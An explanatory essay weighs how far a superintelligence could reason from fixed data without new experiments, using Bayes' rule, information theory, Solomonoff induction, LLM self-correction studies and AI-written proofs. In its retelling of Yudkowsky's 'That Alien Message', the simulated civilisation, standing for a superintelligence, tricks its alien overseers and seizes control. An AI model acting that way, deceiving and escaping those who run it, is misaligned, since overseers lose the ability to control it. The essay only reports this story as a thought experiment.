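# Whether a superintelligence would need experiments as humans do

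## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical reasoner far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Whether anyone will build one is a separate question from what it could do. The physicist Nielsen (2025) uses a similar definition in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He adds that such systems would still be limited by physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computational complexity (how much calculation a problem requires).

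People learn most things slowly, by testing. This is partly because they overlook possibilities, favour ideas they already hold and make mistakes in long arguments, and tests help them catch these errors. They also need tests because reasoning alone cannot establish many facts about the world. A much better reasoner would make fewer errors but would still be unable to deduce those facts. How far it could get without new data depends on how much of the human need for experiments comes from poor reasoning.

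Writers on this question disagree sharply. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body ages by reading the existing scientific literature and thinking about it. In *That Alien Message*, published the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, claimed that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently, so a better mind could learn far more from the same data.

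Both could be right, because existing data may contain much more than anyone has yet learned from it but still lack the answer about ageing.

### Three meanings of "without empirical feedback"

Empirical feedback means new observations or experimental results that can correct a conclusion or plan someone has already formed. An observation here is data gathered without acting on the thing observed, such as an astronomer's record of a star's brightness. An experiment, or intervention, produces data by changing something on purpose and seeing what follows. The claim that a superintelligence could do without empirical feedback can be read in at least three ways, and people often switch between them when arguing about it.

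On the most extreme reading, the reasoner has no observations at all. It could still do mathematics, since a proof holds whatever the world is like, but it would have no grounds for believing in oceans or cells. Almost nobody argues that a reasoner could learn about the world without observations, and Yudkowsky explicitly rejects the idea. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (2007), he compares forming accurate beliefs without enough evidence to driving a car without fuel. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), he praises Einstein for reasoning his way to a theory of gravity from an armchair, but calls him "still data-driven" because Einstein used the data he already had more effectively than others did.

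A more serious reading gives the reasoner fixed data, a stock of past observations and experimental records to which nothing is added. An example is an AI system that has read the whole scientific literature and then lost all contact with the world. It would still rely on experiments, because the literature contains the results of those that people have already run and written up. It could make some progress with these records alone. Nielsen remarks that putting together knowledge from published work is much of what an outstanding scientist does anyway. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that a reasoner can often skip a test because earlier observations already contain the answer.

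Kelly denies that this would work for ageing, and Reed (2026) has more recently made a similar argument. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, he argues that AI systems improving themselves inside a datacentre would not become superintelligent across the board, because the relevant data for most tasks does not exist anywhere. Learning more from each piece of data would not help, he says, when there is no data to learn from. For example, the internet holds plenty of advice on how to negotiate but very little record of the steps of actual negotiations. Reed admits that his view of what data the AI companies hold is partly a guess. "No relevant data" is also a strong claim, since advice about a task usually carries some information about the task. On his argument, though, the disagreement is about what the existing data contains, which a reasoner's skill cannot settle.

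On the remaining reading, the reasoner keeps receiving new observations but cannot experiment. Astronomy is the science closest to this. Astronomers cannot move a star, but they can predict an eclipse and see whether they were right. A reasoner that can only observe can therefore still discover some of its errors from new data, unlike a reasoner whose data is fixed.

The main dispute is about what a superintelligence could learn from fixed data or from observing without acting. If it can also run experiments, the remaining question is how many it needs and how long it must wait for the results, and on this the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Kelly accepts that a very intelligent machine would speed up science, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a civilisation of brilliant, fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results.

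### How evidence changes a belief

To say how much a reasoner can get from given data, one needs a measure of what data does to belief. A hypothesis is a claim about the world that may be true or false. Its prior is the probability a reasoner gives it before taking some piece of evidence into account, and its posterior is the probability afterwards. Between the two stands the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule connects them, and Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, puts it in one line:

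posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a pump has stopped, and an engineer estimates from long experience that there is a 20% chance a blocked filter is the cause, which is odds of 1 to 4. Her pressure gauge reads low, which happens 80% of the time with a blocked filter and 4% of the time with any other fault. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 4 by 20 gives 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, so she should now think there is about an 83% chance that the filter is blocked.

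Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 stopped pumps, 200 have blocked filters, and 160 of those show a low reading. The other 800 have different faults, and 32 of those show a low reading. So 160 of the 192 pumps with a low reading have a blocked filter.

The prior odds matter as much as the reading. If blocked filters had been rare, with prior odds of 1 to 400, the same reading would have raised those odds to only 1 to 20, and the engineer should still have checked for other faults first.

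Bayes' rule also shows where intelligence can help. The engineer has to think of the blocked filter, give it a sensible prior, and work out how often the gauge would read low under each fault. All of this is reasoning, and people do it badly. Without taking any new measurements, a better reasoner might think of a hypothesis that nobody had considered and notice that old records fit it twenty times better than they fit the accepted view.

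Thinking cannot make data favour one hypothesis over another when both give the data the same probability. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds don't change. Yudkowsky grants in *That Alien Message* that data carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Philosophers speak of underdetermination when several hypotheses fit the available data equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a result in which the posterior probabilities of false hypotheses very probably approach zero as evidence accumulates, but this helps only if the evidence can distinguish the hypotheses. More low readings from the same gauge, for example, cannot distinguish two faults that lower the pressure equally often.

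### Bits, and thirty answers for a billion hypotheses

Likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Counting them in doublings, or bits, is convenient because bits add. A ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence, a ratio of 4 is two bits, and the engineer's ratio of 20 is about 4.3 bits.

Yudkowsky's example in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* is a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets, one of which wins. He imagines a box that always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time, so each beep provides two bits of evidence. A given losing ticket has about one chance in a million of passing ten independent boxes, but there are so many losers that more than a hundred would pass. A ticket that passes fourteen boxes (28 bits) is favoured to be the winner by about 2 to 1, and it takes 34 bits to get the chance of error below 1%. In *Einstein's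 Arrogance* (2007) he applies the same arithmetic to intuition. A brain with 19 bits of evidence cannot find the one right answer among a million, whether by conscious reasoning or by a hunch.

A bit is also a unit of information, the amount needed to settle a question between two equally probable answers. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the lottery essay pointed out that strength of evidence and information in an answer are different quantities, though they share a unit, much as motion and heat are different forms of energy both measured in joules. The counting of answers below uses bits of information.

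Suppose a reasoner has a billion equally probable hypotheses, exactly one of them true, and each yes-or-no answer rules out half of those that remain. Ten answers leave about a million, twenty leave about a thousand, and thirty leave one, because 2 to the thirtieth power is slightly more than a billion. Thirty answers are only thirty bits of data, and a single photograph holds millions. This is the main reason some people expect a superintelligence to need so little data.

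The sum depends on each answer splitting the remaining hypotheses evenly. The philosopher of science John Norton gives a small version in *Less Evidence is Better* (2015), his account of a talk by Agnes Bolinska. Someone has to find an unknown number between 1 and 128. Asking "Is it greater than 64?" and then halving again each time finds it in seven questions. Asking "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on takes about 64 on average. If "yes" has probability p and "no" has probability q, the information to expect from a question is

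−p log₂ p − q log₂ q

which comes to 1 bit for an even split and only 0.0659 bits for "Is it 1?". Norton adds that in real life one may not be able to choose the question so well, and may have to make do with "Is the number prime?" or "Is it divisible by 7?". By the same formula those are worth about 0.80 and 0.59 bits as opening questions. With a billion hypotheses, going through them one at a time would take some 500 million questions on average.

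So thirty answers is the minimum for picking one hypothesis out of a billion. *That Alien Message* states that, in general, one more bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. Actual data usually removes much less. If a question splits the possibilities evenly but its answer is wrong one time in ten, the answer carries only about half a bit, so nearly twice as many answers are needed. Most of the millions of bits in a photograph are redundant or irrelevant to the question. And if the true hypothesis is not among the billion, even thirty perfect answers will lead to a false hypothesis or to none.

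Bolinska's own example was the structure of molecules, where chemists also start with many candidates and narrow them down. She found that the rules of stereochemistry, which govern how atoms can be arranged in space, narrowed the candidates far more effectively than X-ray images did, partly because people can interpret an X-ray image in more than one way. This gives some reason to think that a reasoner with fixed data could make progress by using existing knowledge instead of new measurements. But chemists had drawn those rules from earlier experiments, so the example doesn't suggest that a reasoner could succeed with no data at all.

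### Four jobs that an experiment can do

Sorting hypotheses is only part of what people use experiments for. It helps to separate four jobs:

- An experiment can catch an error of reasoning. When a long argument ends in a prediction and the prediction fails, something in the argument was wrong, even if nobody yet knows which step.
- It can tell hypotheses apart, as the pressure gauge did for the engineer.
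- It can reveal what causes what. People who take vitamins may be healthier because of the vitamins, or because people who look after themselves tend to buy them. Handing out the vitamins by the toss of a coin separates the two.
- It can replace a calculation. Engineers know the equations for the flow of air, but solving them in full for a whole aircraft is an enormous task, so they put a model in a wind tunnel and measure.

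One test can do several of these at once, which makes it hard to say how much of it a better reasoner could have done without. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and that the fallout killed people. They had believed that lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb, would stay inert, but it did not. If the nuclear data of the time already implied this, the designers had made an error of reasoning that a more careful mind would have caught without a test. If the data left the matter open, somebody had to measure how lithium-7 behaves, though it would have been far better to do so in a laboratory.

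Whether greater intelligence removes the need for experiments may therefore depend on the job the experiment does. Better reasoners should make fewer errors for a test to catch. Telling hypotheses apart depends on what the data contains, and finding causes depends on how far observation can replace intervention. Replacing a measurement with a calculation takes computing power and knowledge of the system's starting state. Kelly's example of ageing involves all of these. Biologists have rival theories to choose between, must find out which changes in a cell drive ageing and which merely accompany it, and cannot yet calculate a cell's behaviour from its chemistry.

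## Experiments as a check on error-prone reasoning

If people run experiments partly to catch their own mistakes, a reasoner that makes fewer mistakes should need fewer experiments. Yudkowsky developed this idea in three 2008 essays, now on the website Read the Sequences: *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, *When Science Can't Help* and *Faster Than Science*.

He starts from the rules by which scientists settle disputes. A scientist with a theory wins by making a new prediction, confirming it in an experiment, and having other people repeat the experiment with the same result. Yudkowsky thinks these rules exist because nobody can rely on scientists to judge evidence fairly. They become attached to their own theories, and scolding them for it does no good. The rules put the stubbornness to use, since a scientist who badly wants to win has to run an experiment that she might lose. His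 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People misjudge evidence, especially evidence about their own ideas.
2. The rules of science allow for this by requiring so much evidence that even a biased scientist can hardly misread it.
3. A correct calculation with Bayes' rule gives the right degree of belief from whatever evidence there is, often well before that much has piled up.
4. So part of the evidence that scientists require makes up for human weakness, and a reasoner without the weakness could manage without that part.

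*Faster Than Science* adds that whenever a scientist changes his mind for a bad reason, such as prejudice or fashion, somebody has to find another good argument to bring him back. Yudkowsky doesn't think these failures are all innocent. In some fields, he says, people with academic power keep demanding more evidence long after the existing evidence has made the answer clear.

One of his examples is his own belief, as a young man, that consciousness came from closed timelike curves (paths through spacetime that loop back into their own past). He had been careful to choose a theory with testable predictions, so by the ordinary rules he could have spent ten years testing it, got a negative result, and remained in good standing. A better reasoner would have dropped the idea at once. His example also shows how convincing a bad theory can seem to the person who holds it, which is why the rules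 exist.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the surplus of evidence is. Some of the apparent surplus comes from repeating experiments to guard against flukes and faulty instruments, not bad reasoning. Even a perfect reasoner would want a second measurement if the first instrument might be broken. The third premise also describes an ideal. Yudkowsky writes that science assumes people are "too stupid and self-deceiving to just use Solomonoff induction", a method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates on all the data. No computer can carry it out, so a superintelligence would also fall short of it, though presumably by less than people do.

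His main example doesn't help much either. He holds that a careful reasoner should already accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Physicists still disagree about that interpretation, so it can't serve as an example of reasoning reaching the truth before experiment.

His argument is stronger when he points out how much scientists already rely on untested judgement. Suppose one of the roughly 4 billion equations that fit into 32 bits is true. Raising that equation to a probability of 10% takes about 29 bits of evidence, and going from 10% to 90% takes only about 6 more. So by the time a physicist thinks an equation is worth testing, they already have most of the evidence they need. Much of that evidence came from earlier observations, but someone still had to work out the equation from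 them, and no rule of science explains how to do that.

### New predictions and old evidence

Scientists traditionally give a theory more credit for predicting something new than for explaining something they already knew. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "crutch" for the rule that only new observations count. Their example of an older observation is the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had measured before Einstein explained it. They say a civilisation needs the rule if its members suffer from hindsight bias (feeling, after learning an answer, that one would have expected it) and confirmation bias (noticing mainly what supports one's view), and if some of them cheat.

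Philosophers call this the question of prediction versus accommodation, where accommodation means fitting a theory to facts already known. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that successful predictions support a theory more than accommodated facts do, while John Stuart Mill held that the timing makes no difference.

Bayes' rule seems to favour Mill, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when somebody collected the evidence. But the timing can reveal something about how the theorist arrived at the theory. Suppose one theorist writes down a single theory, gives it even odds, and then looks up ten yes-or-no facts, each of which a false theory has an even chance of getting right. If all ten match, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, because a false theory would get them all right only once in 1,024 tries.

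Another theorist looks at the facts first, then tries a thousand variants of a theory and finds only one that fits. Suppose there was again one chance in two that one of her variants was true, with each equally likely. The variant that fits then has roughly even odds of being true, because if all thousand were false, about one of them would still fit by luck.

The ten facts are equally strong evidence in the second case, but the prior differs because each variant started with one chance in two thousand. A reasoner that remembers how many variants it tried can correct for this itself and then give old facts their full weight. People are bad at this because they forget the versions they threw away, and the one they kept soon feels like the obvious choice.

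That supports Yudkowsky and Soares, with one reservation. Cheating is a problem between people, and one of them reasoning better doesn't remove it. A colleague who sees only the finished theory can't tell which of the two theorists wrote it, but a prediction recorded before the experiment settles the question easily. People deciding whether to believe a superintelligence would therefore still need new predictions, even though it might not need them to convince itself.

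### How much a passed test adds

The value of a test depends on how good the reasoning was beforehand. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and its conclusion stands only if every step is right. If each step is independently right with probability r, the whole argument is right with probability r¹⁰⁰, which is about 37% when r is 99% and about 99% when r is 99.99%.

An experiment can then test the conclusion. If 95% of true theories and 5% of false ones would pass, passing multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by 95/5, or 19, and failing divides them by 19.

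| Reasoner | Before the test | After passing | After failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% per step | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 99.99% per step | 0.990 | 0.9995 | 0.84 |
| 99.99% per step, with one premise only 90% likely | 0.89 | 0.994 | 0.30 |

The error-prone reasoner in the first row starts with a conclusion that is more likely wrong than right, and passing the test makes it fairly safe. A second, independent pass would raise the probability that it is right to about 0.995, slightly higher than the careful reasoner's with no tests. Thinking and testing can therefore substitute for each other, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

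The careful reasoner in the second row gains much less from a passed test. After a failed test, it should still be 84% confident in its conclusion, because a fault in the test is more likely than a fault in the argument. This is reasonable only if the reasoner is as reliable as it thinks. If it overestimates its reliability, it will dismiss results that should have corrected it.

Better reasoners may also attempt longer arguments. At 99.99% reliability per step, an argument of 10,000 steps has about a 0.37 chance of being right, the same as an argument of 100 steps at 99% per step. Greater reliability therefore reduces the need for tests less if the reasoner uses it to attempt longer arguments.

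These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody checks one step against another, and neither is quite true of real arguments. People notice when two ways of deriving a quantity give different results. If such checks caught nine errors in ten, the 99% reasoner's chance would rise from 0.37 to about 0.90 without any experiment. Errors also cluster, because one misunderstanding can cause mistakes in many steps. For a given error rate per step, clustering makes a flawless argument more likely but checking less useful, since the checker may share the misunderstanding. An argument with a bad step can also reach a true conclusion by luck.

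A larger gap in the calculation is that it covers only the reasoning steps, and flawless steps cannot correct a false premise. In the table's last row, the careful reasoner starts from a premise that is only 90% likely, and the chance of a true conclusion drops to 0.89 despite the careful steps. An experiment that bears on the premise then becomes valuable again. The Castle Bravo designers' belief that lithium-7 would stay inert was such a premise, and more care in the later steps would not have corrected their estimate of the yield.

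### Hallquist's objection and Alexander's reply

In *LessWrong against scientific rationality* (2015), the blogger Topher Hallquist wrote that attacking mainstream scientific rationality was "always the entire point" of Yudkowsky's essays. (LessWrong is the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.) Hallquist argued that even if an ideal reasoner wouldn't need the rules of science, people are not ideal reasoners. He compared throwing out the rules to arguing for anarchy because Superman, if he existed, would make the police unnecessary. He thought that science's social rules and institutions may be the only way for ordinary people to make progress on very hard questions. Even the best experts make mistakes, which is why they have other experts check their work.

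The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*. He accepts that Yudkowsky is often overconfident but says Hallquist has misread Yudkowsky. Alexander sees clear thinking as a skill people can learn in addition to their scientific training, and he wants cancer researchers to be good at both clear thinking and cell biology. He also points out that people often have to make decisions before the studies that would settle them are done. When his patients ask about a drug, two senior psychiatrists may give him opposite answers, and he can't tell the patients to wait fifty years.

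Alexander's best example is a well-conducted analysis that pooled many parapsychology experiments and found evidence of psychic powers. Chance alone would produce a result that statistically significant about once in eight billion tries. Alexander still doesn't believe in psychic powers, because the claim was so improbable to begin with, and he thinks most people reason the same way without noticing. So somebody has to judge what the results show, even when there are many experiments.

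This works as a defence of learning to reason better. It doesn't address Hallquist's worry about people who trust their own reasoning over the checks, though Alexander isn't really recommending that they do. Hallquist and Alexander hardly disagree about a superintelligence, since Hallquist grants the claim about ideal reasoners for the sake of argument and asks what use it is to anyone else. A superintelligence would be much closer to Superman than people are, but Superman can find out how strong he is by lifting something. A reasoner that skipped tests because its reasoning was good enough would need grounds other than confidence for thinking so, since a bad reasoner can be just as confident.

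### How a reasoner could know its own reliability

A superintelligence can't settle whether its reasoning is sound by reasoning alone, since whatever fault affects its other arguments may affect that one too. It can work through a problem by two different methods and see whether the answers agree. Agreement is good evidence as long as the methods don't share a mistake, but the superintelligence isn't well placed to see which mistakes all of its methods share.

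A reasoner can also check its reasoning by measuring its calibration. It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the claims it holds with 90% confidence are true. Measuring this means comparing the claims with known answers. A reasoner with fixed data could do some of that without new experiments by setting aside the results of old ones, predicting them, and then looking. It could use each result only once, because after that it would already have seen the answer.

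To show with 95% confidence that it makes fewer than one error in 10,000 steps, a reasoner would need about 30,000 checked steps without a mistake. Old records might supply that many for routine questions. They contain the fewest for questions unlike any that people have asked before, where a superintelligence would most need to know how reliable it is. A good score on old problems is some evidence about new ones, but how strong that evidence is depends on how similar the problems are.

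### Whether language models can correct themselves

Today's AI systems let researchers study part of this problem directly. A language model can reread and revise its own answer with no outside information about whether it was right, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks this way, according to the summary in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026).

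Later results are more mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) examined 29 models on yes-or-no questions about a text, school arithmetic problems, and problems about inferring causes from correlations. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models with results on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic, and 9 of 26 on inferring causes. In other cases it helped a great deal. For example, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, rose from 17% to 43% on the arithmetic problems.

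Zhang separates the share of wrong answers that revision repairs from the share of right answers that it spoils. The overall effect depends on both, and on how good the model was to start with:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × repair rate) − (share right at first × spoiling rate)

When revising its arithmetic answers, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of the wrong ones and spoiled 19% of the right ones. Its accuracy still rose by about 25 points, because most of its answers had been wrong. On the reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But its accuracy fell by about a point, because around 89% of its answers had been right, so it spoiled more answers than it corrected. At the 70B model's rates, revising lowers the accuracy of any model that is right more than about 87% of the time.

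The same formula implies that a very good reasoner benefits from checking its own work only if it almost never changes a right answer to a wrong one. For example, a reasoner might get 99.99% of its steps right and fix every mistake when it rechecks them. Rechecking would still make it less accurate overall if it spoiled more than about one right step in 10,000.

Whether a model can revise its answers without making right ones wrong seems to depend partly on how easy the answers are to check. Stav and colleagues asked five models to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula, a task where answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Revision removed about two-thirds of the models' errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65% correct, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. On two sets of harder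 reasoning and knowledge questions, where a model can't verify an answer so directly, up to 13% of answers went from right to wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only about one point on expert-level exam questions, which is small enough to be chance.

*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, found that beyond some point, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy. This may be partly because harder questions tend to get longer answers. Still, the finding doesn't support the idea that more reflection must eventually catch every mistake.

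Zhang's study also bears on whether a model's answers indicate when they are likely to be wrong. He trained a separate program to decide from a model's first answer, including signs of the model's confidence, whether to revise it. With the model Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, keeping every first answer gave 81% accuracy, revising every answer gave 72%, and revising selectively gave 86%. So the first answers did contain some information about their own reliability. With another model, on the questions about causes, the program never got above the original 56%, although revising every answer would have reached 84%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. The program also depended on outside feedback, because it learned what the signs meant from questions whose correct answers the researchers already had.

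The two studies show that finding one's own errors is a separate ability from reasoning well, and that the gains are largest where there is a definite way to check the answer. They don't show what a superintelligence could do. Most of the models in both studies are small or cheap, and the best of them lag behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematics has the most definite check. Mathematicians can formalise a proof by writing it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. The checker doesn't observe the world, so a reasoner cut off from new data could run it as often as it liked. But as with an experiment, the result doesn't depend on how confident the reasoner is.

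Without such a check, AI-written proofs have been hard to trust. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that several purported solutions to these problems looked credible at first, but experts soon questioned them.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger set of results, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledged that the others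 could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One had a wrong plus or minus sign and the other two depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. This is a small example of errors that are not independent. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae credits outside experts.

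After one day, these 17 papers were about 2% of the total, but nobody knows what a full review would find. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

Checking can be fairly quick. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Checking matters more for longer proofs. OpenAI also says that its model has proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, in an unreleased proof of 1,147 pages. If each page contained twenty steps and the model got 99.99% of them right, the chance of a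 flawless proof would be only about one in ten. Understandably, the physicists deciding what to do with the proof want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

Lean can't check whether a mathematician has formalised the right statement. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the accompanying Lean code and found that they did not match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. This mismatch is probably harmless, but in another case a computer might verify a statement slightly different from the one mathematicians care about, and somebody would have to read both to notice.

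A superintelligence, then, would not need experiments to catch errors of pure deduction. It could make mistakes at a modest rate and let a proof checker such as Lean find them. Arguments about the physical world are only partly deductive. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, but people learned from measurements how closely those equations describe real water.

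## How much a fixed body of data can establish

The measurements that link the Navier–Stokes equations to real water are already on record, so nobody has to repeat them. A reasoner with fixed data could keep learning from such records as long as they contain something people have missed. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky uses a story to argue that people have missed a great deal.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The flickers, read as ones and zeros, form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. The grid holds about 4.2 million bits and takes a month and a half to arrive. Then the flickering stops for ten years.

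People study the grid and settle on two leading theories, that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton (a set of cells that change according to a simple rule). The first 128 bits of a second grid rule out the automaton theory. Physicists then work out how the objects move, and they heavily revise their equations after the third grid. The next four grids add almost nothing.

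The grids turn out to be frames of a video, sent by slow and not very bright aliens who are running the human world as a simulation. The people, who have ten years to think about each frame, stand for a superintelligence. They eventually trick the aliens and take control. Yudkowsky then claims that in our own world, a superintelligence connected to a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by "the third frame of a falling apple". The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics," but still "under direct consideration". He adds that the superintelligence might even guess the theory from the first frame, if it could see a bent blade of grass.

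The story is less one-sided than this claim suggests. A whole civilisation of brilliant people thinks for ten years but cannot choose between two theories until it receives 128 new bits. Those few bits are enough only because people had already worked out both theories in detail.

### What limits a reasoner with fixed data

The limit that Yudkowsky accepts, an expected half of the remaining probability at most for each new bit, is easy to derive when every hypothesis predicts the bit with certainty. Suppose the hypotheses that predict a 1 have total probability p. If a 1 arrives, it removes the others, which hold 1 − p. If a 0 arrives, it removes p. The share that the reasoner should expect to remove is

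p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is largest when p is one half, and is then one half itself. A lucky bit can do much better. If hypotheses with only a thousandth of the probability predict a 1 and a 1 arrives, it removes 99.9% of the probability. But that should happen only once in a thousand times, and the expected share is just 0.2%.

A more general limit comes from a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Let X be the answer to some question, Y the data, and Z anything a reasoner works out from Y without looking at the world again. Then

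I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other on average. Someone who has both Y and Z knows no more about X than someone who has only Y, since Z came from Y. Throwing Y away and keeping Z can't improve matters.

Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a car's number plate until a person can read it. But if two different plates would have produced exactly the same blur, the software can choose between them only by using prior knowledge about number plates. Neither better software nor a better mind would change this. *That Alien Message* gives a special case, which is that a redundant message can't convey more than a compressed version of itself.

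The theorem applies to a superintelligence too, but it doesn't show that people are near the limit. The product of two primes determines both, so someone who has the product has all the information needed to identify them. But if the primes are large enough, nobody can find them. Mutual information measures what a reasoner with unlimited computing power could conclude, and a reasoner with less can get closer to that limit by thinking more. Yudkowsky compares the limit to the power of a supernova, which is finite but far too great for a fireproof suit to withstand.

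The webcam claim is interesting mainly if the reasoner has no other information, because a reasoner that had read physics textbooks would already know general relativity.

### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for the best possible use of data is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints out a sequence of observations, and it considers every possible program. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of

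2⁻ᴸ

so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The reasoner discards any program whose output disagrees with the data so far. To predict the next bit, it adds up the weights of the surviving programs that print a 1 and compares them with the weights of those that print a 0. A program that simply stores the data and prints it back always survives, but it is about as long as the data and so has very little weight.

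This method makes few mistakes in total if the true rule is short. Suppose the data come from a 1,000-bit program, which starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Whenever the reasoner predicts a bit wrongly, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were also wrong, and the reasoner discards them. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after 1,000 mistakes at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ remains. The true program is never discarded, so it must hold all of that remaining weight, and the reasoner can make no further mistakes even if the sequence goes on forever.

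For data that are partly random, *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* cites a similar result by Solomonoff. The sum of the squared differences between his method's probabilities and the true ones stays within a limit set by the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Hutter (2007) points out in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that Solomonoff's prior also avoids a problem with many standard priors. They give a universal law, such as "all ravens are black", a probability of zero, so no number of black ravens can raise it.

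These results concern the total number of errors. Hutter says that the guarantees for any particular moment are weak. Three frames of video come very early in the sequence, and a reasoner that will make at most 1,000 mistakes could make many of them in the first few thousand bits.

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever print another bit. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI, a hypothetical agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions, as more a formal definition than an algorithm. Even a simplified version would be infeasible if it searched by brute force, because there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A real superintelligence would need shortcuts for finding good hypotheses, and any shortcut might miss the true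 one.

### Which theories count as simple

The weights are also a problem because they depend on program length, which varies with the machine that runs the program, just as the length of a recipe depends on whether the cook already knows how to make a white sauce. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the choice of machine a big open question and say that no answer is in sight. However, changing the machine changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant, because one machine can imitate another using a translation program of fixed length.

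With a short record, that constant can exceed the information in the data. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the sequence, there is no guarantee of predicting any of it correctly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues more generally that enough data will eventually outweigh any prior, but that priors matter in practice and a reasoner should choose them sensibly. Some researchers have proposed using only machines that a standard reference machine can imitate with a short program, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that someone then has to choose the reference machine.

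For an agent that acts, the choice of prior can matter much more. Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes AIXI nearly certain it will never receive reward again if it departs from a fixed way of behaving. As long as that behaviour brings a tolerable reward, AIXI sticks to it. Its observations then fit the false belief exactly as well as they fit the truth, so the belief never weakens. A single departure would disprove the belief, but AIXI doesn't try one because it expects to lose all future reward.

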